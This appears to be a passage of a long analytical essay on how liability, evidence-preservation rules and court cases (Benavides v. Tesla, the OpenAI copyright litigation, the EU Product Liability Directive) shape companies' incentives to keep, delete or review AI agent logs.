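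Deleting nearly everything makes selective deletion harder to detect. Suppose half of 100 disputed logs would hurt the company and half would help it. If the company deletes only the 50 harmful logs, every missing log is harmful. If it also deletes 45 of the helpful ones, 95 logs are missing and 53% of them are harmful, so a juror who assumed that any missing log had an even chance of being harmful would be nearly right. But the company would also lose most of the evidence that could have helped it.

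Insurance reduces a company's incentive to delete records of failure. If an insurer pays everything above the first $100,000 of liability but none of the penalty, the penalty needed to deter deletion at a = 0.9 falls from $960,000 to $60,000. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) cites evidence that American doctors rarely pay malpractice claims themselves and that the insurance limit typically caps what patients recover. It also notes that premiums can rise sharply after a claim, so a claim can still cost an insured company money.

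The effect of reputation is less clear. A leaked log can embarrass a company, which makes keeping logs riskier, but a public finding that the company destroyed evidence may embarrass it much more.

Finally, V covers only what the company can learn from a record now. Suppose there is a 10% chance that researchers will later develop a method that makes an old failure worth $5,000. This adds $500 to the expected value of keeping the log and lowers the penalty needed at a = 0.9 from $960,000 to $460,000. But if most of the benefit would go to other developers or to the public, the company has little reason to count it.

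### Choosing not to look

A company can keep its logs but avoid reading them, so that no report on their contents exists. If its engineers review old runs and find that the agent often uses outdated lists, their report may later show that the company knew about the problem before the next accident.

Economists have argued that liability should usually encourage companies to look for faults. Under *strict liability*, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), as Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarize it, showed that this rule leads the company to acquire the right amount of information and take the right amount of care. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has a hidden fault that will cause $1 million in harm. Reviewing the logs would cost $20,000 and reveal any fault, which would cost $30,000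 to fix. Because the company must pay for the harm whether or not it knew about the fault, it expects to pay $100,000 if it skips the review, but only $23,000 if it spends $20,000 on the review and an average of $3,000 on the fix.

Under a *negligence* rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that the incentive to gather information then depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts consider the company's failure to inform itself as well as its precautions. In a separate 1992 paper, Kaplow and Shavell argued that a negligence rule can lead companies to spend too much on information, because those that learn how to meet the standard escape liability entirely.

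In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) objects that the argument for strict liability assumes victims can get evidence from somewhere other than the company. A person who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical has to show that the chemical can cause it. Often only the manufacturer could realistically have done the research, and if it did none, the victim has no case. Wagner calls this immunity for ignorance. In the example, suppose victims can prove their claims only 10% of the time without the company's own review. Ignorance then costs the company an expected $10,000, less than the $23,000 it would spend on looking and fixing. The expected harm is still $100,000, but the victims bear most of it. Looking becomes worthwhile for the company only if victims can prove their claims at least 23% of the time.

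Finding a fault also carries what Wagner calls a penalty for knowledge. If the fault has already caused another $1 million in harm, finding it could give the earlier victims the proof they need. If their chance of winning rises from 10% to certainty, the review adds $900,000 to the company's expected liability before it prevents any harm. Some courts excuse a manufacturer whose research was state of the art, but Wagner considers this protection unreliable. Plaintiffs often choose which court hears the case, and a testing program that falls slightly short may lose the protection while its results remain available as evidence. Similarly, a company that reviews a small sample of its logs and finds a fault could be in a worse legal position than one that reviews none.

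Regulators may also demand more tests from a manufacturer that reports a hazard, or restrict its product, while one with nothing to report may escape their attention. Wagner (2004) argues more generally that when the stakes are high, companies resist producing incriminating information and spend money to discredit public research into the harms they cause.

Wagner's evidence fits this theory but doesn't isolate the effect of lawsuits. More than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research available, but she also blames weak markets for safety information and poor regulation. Testing is expensive, so some manufacturers would presumably have skipped it even if no victim could sue. Researchers could at least partially assess the hazards of 94% of pesticides, which face stricter testing requirements, compared with about 10% of unregulated chemicals.

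Her argument applies to *latent harms*, which appear long after their cause and are hard to trace to it. She acknowledges that it may not hold for immediate injuries, where the victim can prove the cause more easily. The refund accident is an immediate injury. The customer can see that the company took money back from her account, and the payment processor has a record of it. An agent that screens loan applications could do more latent harm by wrongly rejecting slightly more people from certain neighborhoods. Each applicant would see their own rejection, but the pattern might be visible only to someone who compared thousands of logs.

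A chemical manufacturer that never runs a study leaves no results for a plaintiff to find, but an AI company that never reads its logs may still have them, and a plaintiff's expert can read them. Not looking therefore protects the company mainly if it also deletes the logs before it has a duty to preserve them. A company that keeps logs for 30 days and never reviews them systematically could get much the same protection as a manufacturer that runs no tests, without anyone having to identify a harmful record.

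Insurance reduces the temptation to delete records, but it can also make ignorance more attractive. Bajtelsmit and Thistle study a company that can learn for free whether an accident would cause large or small losses. The information helps it choose the right precautions, but also exposes it to *classification risk*, the risk of learning that it belongs in a more expensive category. In an invented example, an insurer charges an uninformed company $55,000. If the company investigates, it has an equal chance of paying $8,000 or $96,000, including the cost of better precautions. The average is $52,000, so investigating saves $3,000 on average, but a cautious company might prefer the certain $55,000.

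This result depends on strong assumptions in Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model: courts make no mistakes, insurers can see how much care a company takes, and the company dislikes risk. A large developer with plenty of cash may care little about an $88,000 difference in premiums, so the argument probably matters more for small firms. Bajtelsmit and Thistle's earlier work on a related model found that investigating is worthwhile after all if insurers can't tell whether a company has done it.

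Companies can also remain ignorant without anyone deciding that they should. Wagner cites research by Eads and Reuter showing that safety information is often scattered among divisions, so senior managers may never see it. She also cites the observation that managers who put off dealing with a costly problem may have been promoted or left the company by the time it causes harm. In an AI company, one team might read customer complaints while another trains on the logs, with neither responsible for looking for patterns across both.

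Training on its logs makes it harder for a company to claim that it knew nothing about a failure, because a low score in the retraining pipeline records that the company's own software treated the run as a failure. If 300 runs that used outdated lists received low scores, a plaintiff could argue that the company knew about the problem or should have known. The company could reply that no employee had looked at those scores and that low scores have many causes. This reply would be weaker if an engineer had raised the penalty for using outdated lists, because that change would be hard to explain unless someone had noticed the problem.

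## When must a company stop deleting logs, and what follows if they are missing?

The keep-or-delete model used an invented number as the penalty for a missing record. In an American federal court, the penalty depends mostly on when and why the log disappeared. A company that deletes a log on schedule, before anyone has threatened to sue, usually faces no penalty. If an employee deletes the same log after the threat in order to defeat the lawsuit, the company can lose the whole case. Many agent logs will probably fall between these two cases, deleted after the threat by an automatic process that nobody remembered to switch off.

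### When the duty begins

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. The duty to preserve them comes instead from the common law, the rules judges have built up through their decisions, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015). A claim letter or a demand can trigger this duty, for example, according to Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods.

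A company must start preserving logs when it should reasonably expect a lawsuit, and it can't delay that duty by refusing to think about one. In a 2011 decision about the retention policy of Rambus, a memory designer, a federal appeals court held that a lawsuit need not be imminent, though a distant possibility isn't enough. A developer whose agents carry out millions of tasks a day can be sure that some will lead to lawsuits, but that doesn't oblige it to keep every log. The duty begins when it should expect a dispute about something in particular.

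In the refund case, the two sides would argue about whether the duty to keep the logs began on day 10, ten days before the customer's letter. The company had discovered its mistake by then, but the sums were $30 each, and it may have expected complaints rather than lawsuits. The customer's lawyer would look for signs that it expected a lawsuit, such as a call to its insurer or, especially, a claim of privilege over a memo from day 10. One kind of privilege covers material that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit, so a company that claims it for that memo has more or less admitted that the duty had begun.

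Before a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, routine deletion is usually lawful. An earlier version of Rule 37(e), quoted by e-Discovery Team, shielded companies from most sanctions for records lost through the "routine, good-faith operation" of a computer system. The present rule applies only to records that a company should have preserved for a lawsuit. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) suggests that companies may delete exploratory prompts and drafts that don't inform a business decision. But some industries have laws that require particular records, and a deletion schedule isn't routine if a company adopts it to get rid of evidence for a lawsuit it already foresees.

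With a seven-day retention period, the company would have deleted the refund log three days before anyone noticed the mistake. A federal court would probably reject the customer's complaint about the missing log.

### How much the company has to keep

Once the duty to preserve evidence begins, it covers relevant material within reason. Rule 26 limits discovery to what is relevant to a claim or defense and proportional to the needs of the case, and judges generally apply similar standards to preservation. To assess proportionality, they weigh the amount of money in dispute, the importance of the material, each side's resources and access to it, and the burden of producing it.

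The refund run is clearly relevant, as are the system prompt in force that day, the code that checked the amounts, the January list and any earlier runs in which the agent used an old list. Most of the agent's other runs are irrelevant, but the company has to keep them long enough to search for relevant ones. If an average run is one megabyte, storing 100,000 runs takes 100 gigabytes and costs a few dollars a month. The company would struggle to argue that storage costs alone made keeping the runs disproportionate. It could more plausibly cite the cost of reviewing the logs and the privacy of the other customers who appear in them.

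JD Supra explains that, under the official notes to Rule 37(e), reasonable steps to preserve records need not be perfect. But K&L Gates warns that a litigation hold that only tells employees not to delete anything may achieve nothing if a vendor's settings keep overwriting the records.

### What a judge can do about a missing log

A judge applying Rule 37(e) begins with three questions:

1. Did the company have a duty to preserve the log when it disappeared?
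2. Did it lose the log because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is the log impossible to restore or replace from another source?

If any answer is no, the rule provides no remedy. Otherwise the judge considers the harm to the other side and may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice." The judge can, for example, award costs or let both sides tell the jury about the loss.

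Rule 37(e) reserves the harshest sanctions for a company that acted with "intent to deprive another party of the information's use in the litigation." Gross negligence isn't enough. These sanctions are dismissing the company's claims, entering judgment against it, or instructing jurors to infer that the missing logs would have hurt its case. Federal judges can't use their general powers or state law to impose them without finding that intent, according to the rule's official note, which *Amended Rule 37(e)* summarizes.

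| What happened to the refund log | Likely result in federal court |
|---|---|
| A seven-day schedule deleted it before anyone noticed the mistake | No remedy, because the duty had not begun |
| The company ordered a hold on day 21, but a fault in the vendor's software deleted the log anyway | Probably no remedy, because the company took reasonable steps |
| Nobody told the vendor, but the model's developer kept a full copy | No remedy under Rule 37(e), though the company may have to pay for the search |
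| Nobody told the vendor, and no copy survives | Measures to cure the harm, if the customer's case suffered |
| A manager read the letter and let the deletion run so that the customer couldn't get the log | Possibly an adverse inference, or even judgment for the customer |

The cases in the last two rows may look identical from outside, because in both, software automatically deleted the log on day 30. The customer's lawyer would have to prove what the manager knew and wanted, probably from circumstantial evidence. It would help her if the company had suspended deletion only for logs that supported its defense.

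This difficulty lowers the expected penalty in the keep-or-delete model. Suppose a missing log would have added $1 million to the company's liability. A court finds intent in one such case in five, and the company then pays the full $1 million. In the other four it pays $50,000 in costs. The expected penalty is

(0.2 × $1,000,000) + (0.8 × $50,000) = $240,000.

That is a quarter of the $960,000 needed to save the log once training has captured 90% of its value. The intent test keeps honest companies from being ruined by a forgotten setting, but it also keeps the penalty for forgetting fairly low.

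*Rule 37(e)* leaves the law on physical evidence unchanged. In some federal courts, a company could therefore face an adverse inference for carelessly scrapping a robot after an accident, but not for carelessly deleting the robot's log.

### California and England

In California's state courts, the duty to preserve evidence also begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, which a state appeals court explained in 2023 means probable or likely, rather than remotely possible. A California statute still protects routine, good-faith deletion, much as the old federal rule did, but the same court held that this protection ends once the duty begins. California has no equivalent of Rule 37(e)'s single test for every serious sanction. Judges can choose from a range of penalties for misuse of discovery, and a standard jury instruction lets jurors infer that evidence was unfavorable to a party if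 they find that the party intentionally concealed or destroyed it.

In England, the duty to preserve documents begins as soon as a lawsuit is contemplated, according to Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026). It covers even documents that hurt a party's own case. In the business courts, reasonable steps include suspending deletion, writing to relevant current and former employees, and trying to stop outside firms from destroying documents they hold for the company. When the loss of documents has caused harm, English courts have imposed costs, drawn adverse inferences, ordered forensic recovery and, in serious cases, thrown out a claim or defense. They have no fixed rule limiting adverse inferences to deliberate destruction.

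Misunderstanding the legal procedure does not excuse a company that fails to preserve documents. In *Provimi France v Stour Bay* (2022), a company permanently deleted documents under its retention policy because an in-house lawyer unfamiliar with common-law procedure had misunderstood which ones to keep. Lewis Silkin expects the duty to preserve documents to cover relevant AI prompts, outputs and system logs, although in August 2026 it knew of no English decision on preserving them.

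### Reasoning, other companies' records and old checkpoints

American discovery rules cover "data or data compilations" in any medium, with no exception for machine-written text. In 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to preserve very likely covers a stored chain of thought too, especially when it contains the only explanation of what the agent did. K&L Gates argues that courts may find more harm in the loss of AI records that reveal decision-making missing from the final documents, such as the sentence about January's list.

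The duty to preserve logs generally applies only to records that exist, so a company that never captured the agent's reasoning has not destroyed any. K&L Gates nevertheless suggests turning on logging where necessary once a company expects a lawsuit. The agent may still be paying refunds on day 21, and logs of new runs could show whether it keeps using old lists.

Under Rule 34, a party must produce records held by another company if it controls them, meaning it has a legal right or practical ability to obtain them. If the broadband company's contract lets it export its data from the monitoring vendor, that copy is probably within its control. Subject to Inquiry suggests that courts may find that a business that only licenses an AI tool has less control over the tool's data than OpenAI had over its own. If the broadband company lacks control, the customer can subpoena the vendor, the payment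 processor and the developer. But a company outside the lawsuit usually has no duty to preserve anything until it receives a subpoena or expects to be sued itself, so its routine 30-day deletion may erase the records before a subpoena arrives. A careful lawyer for the customer would therefore write to all four companies on day 20 to ask them to preserve their records.

Some developers return encrypted reasoning to their customers. The broadband company can't read the file, so an engineer might reasonably delete it as clutter. But if the developer has deleted its own copy and can still decrypt the company's, that file could be the only surviving record of why the agent chose January's list.

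The exact model checkpoint is also useful because it lets an expert repeat the run recorded in the log. If the agent uses the January list in 300 of 1,000 repetitions, the customer has strong evidence of a design fault, whereas a single occurrence would make the accident look more like bad luck. The expert would also need the system prompt, the scaffolding, the model's settings and a simulated database that returns the same error. A later checkpoint is a poor substitute because training may have removed the behavior or made it worse.

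K&L Gates and Lewis Silkin discuss prompts, outputs and logs but not model weights, so a court may have to decide from general principles whether the duty to preserve evidence covers a checkpoint. Cost is a weak objection to keeping a single version. If a checkpoint fills two terabytes and storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, keeping the version that the log identifies costs $50 a month. A developer that released a version every five hours and kept every one from the accident to day 10 would pay about $2,450 a month, which is hard to justify for one overdrawn account. The developer may also have lawfully deleted the relevant version before the customer complained.

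Repeated runs also let each side present only the results that help it. *It's time to address preservation of generative AI prompts and outputs* (Lawler, Hamilton and Niemczura, 2025) describes *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a copyright case in which writers had tested ChatGPT before suing. The judge ordered the writers to hand over the prompts and account settings behind the examples in their complaint. OpenAI couldn't obtain the tests that had failed to reproduce the writers' books, because those prompts reflected the thinking of the writers' lawyers. If courts took the same approach to the refund agent, a jury might learn about the 300 failures from one expert and the 700 successes from another.

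### Retraining after the accident

A company that understands a failure will want to train it out of the agent, but it might hesitate if the customer could present the new version as proof that the old one was defective. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence removes much of this worry. Under the rule, nobody can prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning by pointing to a later measure that would have made the injury less likely. Retraining the agent to reject outdated lists and adding a check on the names should both qualify as such measures.

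Rule 407's protection has gaps. If the company argues that nobody could have built a safer agent, the customer can use the retrained version to show that it was possible. The rule also limits only what a jury may hear, so lawyers may still request evidence of the retraining in discovery. And it covers only measures taken after the injury in the case. If the company retrains the agent in April and another customer suffers a similar loss in May, she may be able to use the April change to show that the company knew of the problem. When a pipeline releases several checkpoints a day, nearly every fix comes before some customer's injury. California's state courts offer companies even less protection. Since a 1974 decision by the state's supreme court, plaintiffs there have been able to use later fixes as evidence in strict liability claims over defective products.

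Rule 407 doesn't protect the log of the failed run, because the log records the accident rather than the response to it. Federal courts have usually, though not always, held that the rule doesn't protect reports that analyze an accident afterward either.

A retraining pipeline makes it hard to separate analysis from repair. Suppose it scores the refund run at −1, labels it "outdated list" and generates 500 variations for the next round of training. The company could call the score and label the beginning of the repair, while the customer could call them a finding about what went wrong. The customer probably has the better argument, since neither changes the agent until someone trains on it. Combined with the rules on preservation, this creates an unfortunate incentive, because a company with no reason yet to expect a lawsuit may be safest if it fixes the fault and lets the log of the failure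 expire.

### Getting a log in front of a jury

A party that offers a log at trial must authenticate it by producing enough evidence for a jury to find that the file is what the party says it is. For computer records, Rule 901 allows proof that the system produces accurate results. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) let a qualified person certify the process or the copy in writing instead of testifying. Certifying a copy usually involves a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from a file. If anyone alters a single character of the file, its hash will almost certainly change. A hash from 2:02 on the afternoon of the refunds could show that nobody had edited the log since. But if the export had already cut the account numbers at 512 characters, the hash would verify only the shortened version.

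The rule against hearsay usually stops a party from proving a fact with a statement that someone made outside court. Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the rules of evidence, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule probably doesn't cover AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. An agent's log also contains human statements, such as the employee's request to refund everyone the storm cut off. The customer can normally use that request despite the rule, because an employee of the opposing company made it about a matter within the job.

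The gap could help defendants. A company usually can't use an employee's old email saying it was careful to prove that it was, unless an exception applies. But if an agent wrote in its reasoning that it had checked the list's date, the hearsay rule may not exclude that sentence, even if the agent never checked it. The judge would have to rely on other rules about reliability and unfair prejudice.

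Judges must check that a human expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Proposed Rule 707 addresses the concern that a party might avoid this check by offering an AI system's conclusion without an expert. The committee opened a draft to public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The redraft in Furman's report would apply the same standards to these AI conclusions, require notice to the other side, and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence.

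In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance even the redraft for now. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association had told it that the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026), and the committee planned a small conference on the rule for fall 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version was more than three years from taking effect.

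Most of an agent's log would probably fall outside Rule 707. A line that records a payment isn't an expert opinion, and the agent's reasoning is part of the accident rather than a later analysis of it. The rule would matter if the company had a language model read 100,000 logs and offered the jury the model's conclusion that the agent used outdated lists in only 0.2% of runs.

### Benavides v. Tesla

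On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Tesla has long used driving data from its customers' cars to develop its software, much as newer pipelines use agents' logs to retrain them. After a crash, the car's computer packs files into what Tesla calls a *snapshot* and sends it to the company, whose servers unpack and index them. Tesla can turn the files into a video of what the car detected and planned. The court record does not show clearly whether Tesla's engineers ever used this snapshot for development.

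Benavides Leon's estate sued in 2021, and the plaintiffs first requested the crash data in May 2023. Tesla replied that its search had found camera videos and some diagnostic data but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. It maintained this through two court hearings in 2024. That August, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had held them since the crash. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and proof that Tesla had received it in 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) records that Tesla had possessed the data all along.

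A hacker working with the plaintiffs had found the files within minutes on a copy of the car's computer. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that the car had routinely marked its copy for deletion once Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. It also cites an Autopilot team manager's testimony that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. Tesla disputes that account. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that nobody had actually deleted or corrupted the relevant data.

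The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla had knowingly hidden the snapshot, tried to destroy it and steered a police investigator away from it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla, or at least treat the car's defect as proved. Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer later told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy." Bloom found negligence but not enough evidence of intent, and noted that the plaintiffs had the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the costs of the dispute over the snapshot, including the experts' fees.

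The court could not have imposed the harsher penalty under Rule 37(e), because the plaintiffs had recovered the evidence. If the car's computer had been scrapped and no one had found the server copy, the plaintiffs would have needed to prove intent without the file that revealed Tesla's mistake.

Both sides wanted the jury to see the video. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, which at 62 miles per hour is roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before reaching them. The plaintiffs said the car should have warned McGee, while Tesla said an attentive driver would have had time to react. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida had meanwhile treated a Tesla recall report as an inadmissible later remedy under Rule 407, which distinguishes the record of an accident from a later repair.

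In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, so the company owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages. It is uncertain how much the missing data contributed to the verdict. Tesla argued in its motion that three witnesses had testified solely about data handling and that the plaintiffs' closing argument had wrongly presented it as "consciousness of guilt." One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. Two outside experts interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) instead emphasized Tesla's marketing, weak driver monitoring and failure to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads. A company that avoids the formal sanctions for a missing record may still owe more in damages if jurors hear how it went missing.

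Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July those three states asked the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, and business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

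In October 2025, state judge Michael Robinson sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in a crash lawsuit, as Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit* reported at the time. Electrek's later *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* wrongly attributes that ruling to the trial judge in *Benavides*, a case about a different crash. Robinson found that Tesla had intentionally stripped the file names and metadata from more than 123,000 pages, leaving them "virtually useless" to the plaintiffs. An agent's log without its timestamps and session numbers would be similarly hard to use. Despite his finding, Robinson ordered only fees and costs, though he warned of harsher sanctions.

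### Europe's presumption of defect

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, counts software and AI systems as products. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as is necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. Under Article 10, if the defendant fails to disclose this evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The defendant can rebut this presumption, and the claimant must still prove damage and causation.

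In *Benavides*, Bloom refused to treat the defect as proved because the plaintiffs hadn't shown bad faith or enough harm to their case. A European court applying the Directive to similar facts could presume a defect because Tesla had failed to disclose a file it possessed, without deciding whether anyone meant to hide it. Tesla could offer evidence against that presumption, so it is weaker than the sanction the plaintiffs wanted, but it would be much easier to obtain.

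However, the Directive doesn't impose a general duty to preserve records. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal," and a log that a company deleted on schedule a month earlier arguably isn't. If courts read the article that way, short retention periods will be as useful to a defendant in Europe as in America. A claimant without a log could still ask the court to presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove, but would have to show that it was likely.

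The Directive also doesn't cover many of the accidents that office agents cause, because it compensates individuals for death, injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not for purely financial losses. The refund customer, who missed a rent payment, would probably have no claim under it. Someone injured by a delivery robot would have a claim, and retraining could make the robot's age irrelevant, because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Its preamble says that an AI system's continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification.

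## What did the court fight over ChatGPT logs show?

On December 27, 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copying its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other publishers and a group of authors brought similar cases, and a federal court in Manhattan is handling all of these cases together as *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. District Judge Sidney Stein presides and can review the orders of Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages most disputes about evidence. OpenAI denies infringement and argues that its training is *fair use*, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission.

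ChatGPT's logs matter because the publishers also allege *regurgitation*, meaning that the model repeats passages of their articles word for word. Experts can test whether a model can do this, but only the logs can show how often it happened to real users. Although the case involves consumer chats rather than an agent accident, its court file describes in unusual detail how an AI company kept, deleted and searched its logs.

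### The order to stop deleting

OpenAI keeps recent ChatGPT conversations in searchable tables for about 30 days. It then either deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage, which is much harder to search. Users can trigger deletion by removing a chat or using the Temporary Chat feature.

In January 2024 The Times reminded OpenAI to preserve documents about its models' output, according to a joint filing by the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI answered the next month that it would keep following its privacy policies and that keeping every chat indefinitely wasn't feasible. OpenAI (2025) later told the court that The Times never replied and raised no objection for ten months. OpenAI's account may be incomplete, because the publishers' exhibits include an email from The Times dated five days after a February letter from OpenAI.

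A year later, the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI keep everything. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted. By May 2025 OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do this without an order, and the publishers had submitted figures suggesting the deletions were substantial. On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted." The order covered only future deletions, but it applied even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

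OpenAI asked the judge to withdraw the order. It argued that its users had chosen to delete these chats, which could include household budgets, wedding vows and business plans. It also said that extending the order to every product would take months of engineering work. OpenAI compared the demand to stopping every Gmail user from deleting email in case some messages contained copied articles. It also pointed out that The Times was a paying customer whose contract stopped OpenAI from retaining some of the newspaper's data.

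OpenAI added that, by the publishers' own estimate, only 0.006% of the data might be relevant. That figure supports an argument about burden better than one about relevance, because OpenAI said a full search would cover more than 60 billion records, and 0.006% of 60 billion is 3.6 million.

Belanger (2025), in *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, reported that Stein rejected OpenAI's objections in late June. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025. For four and a half months before that, an order had required OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted.

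The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the order. In May 2025 OpenAI told the court it had begun keeping certain ChatGPT data in a separate legal-hold database. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be hard and took no steps. They cite testimony from an OpenAI engineer, most of which is blacked out in the public copy of their motion. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang called OpenAI's compliance "an ongoing issue."

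### One chat in 3,000

The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's running account of the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. They later reduced the demand to 120 million conversations dated December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost of retrieving, decompressing and de-identifying that many and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step.

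Published figures differ on what share of the preserved chats the sample represented. Some put it at 0.5%, which implies a total of only 4 billion. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's figure of more than 60 billion records, or with the publishers' statement that OpenAI had compressed tens of billions of consumer logs since the lawsuit began. Out of 60 billion records, the sample is about 0.03%, or one chat in 3,000. The 0.5% figure may come from a misplaced decimal point or a narrower count.

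Sample size matters because regurgitation is rare. If it happened in one chat in a million, a sample of 20 million chats would contain about 20 cases, and a sample of 120 million about 120. A sample of one million would have a 37% chance of containing none.

OpenAI then resisted handing over all 20 million. In a November 2025 letter to Wang, it described a proposal to use *n-gram matching*, in which software looks for short sequences of words that a chat shares with an article. The publishers would get the potentially relevant chats and OpenAI would keep the rest. News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's concern for privacy a pretext for withholding evidence.

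Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole de-identified sample. She reasoned that chats without the publishers' content could still be relevant to fair use, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains. A set containing only matches can't show how rare the matches are or what else people use ChatGPT for. Wang found that three safeguards sufficiently protected users: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification, and a court order restricting the publishers' use of the data.

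OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) argued that production on this scale was incompatible with proportionality, and that Wang had minimized users' privacy concerns after calling them sincere. OpenAI also objected to her reliance on a case in which Anthropic had agreed to produce five million conversations, arguing that one company's choice set no precedent for another company's users.

OpenAI had weakened its position by de-identifying all 20 million chats before refusing to produce them. Wang wrote that it had either changed its mind, or had never intended to hand them over and had de-identified them as a tactic or for some unknown reason. She thought neither explanation boded well for the company.

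*OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had relied on a precedent about wiretaps, but Stein found a weaker privacy interest in ChatGPT conversations than in wiretapped ones, because users had voluntarily given their chats to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. He also noted that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. His privacy reasoning would be less convincing for a chat that the user had deleted and OpenAI had kept only because of a court order.

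Sampling works for disputes about how often something happens, but a random sample of one in every 3,000 logs would almost certainly miss the single run that matters in the refund case.

### 19 billion redactions

In August 2025 Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI engineer, estimated that one person spending a fifth of their time on it could de-identify the sample in three to four weeks. OpenAI delivered the sample on December 15 with more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing the next month, Wang calculated that this was over a thousand redactions per chat and called the data "unusable."

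OpenAI said it had added to an existing AI redaction tool and called the redactions "intentionally robust." On January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering facts, it produced a version of the logs with fewer redactions. The news plaintiffs say that even this version hid many of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles.

De-identification on this scale can change the evidence even if no logs are deleted. News articles are full of names, places and dates. If a tool replaces them, a copied passage of 40 words may become several short fragments that no longer match the original, which lowers the measured rate of copying. A publisher's web domain needs much less protection than a user's medical question, so a narrower tool could have preserved more evidence with little loss of privacy.

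### Why OpenAI had 88 million other logs

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs. She told the two sides to agree on how to protect users' privacy, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases, which quotes the instruction. The logs predate OpenAI's filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They are especially useful to the publishers because later chats show only the regurgitation that got past the filter.

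OpenAI had collected the 78 million logs for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study and limit regurgitation. The project began in May 2022, before ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, its staff gathered tens of millions of conversations, built tools to remove personal information from them, and tested for regurgitation. The project also produced a filter to block copied text. News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI already had the 78 million logs by June 2023, six months before The Times sued.

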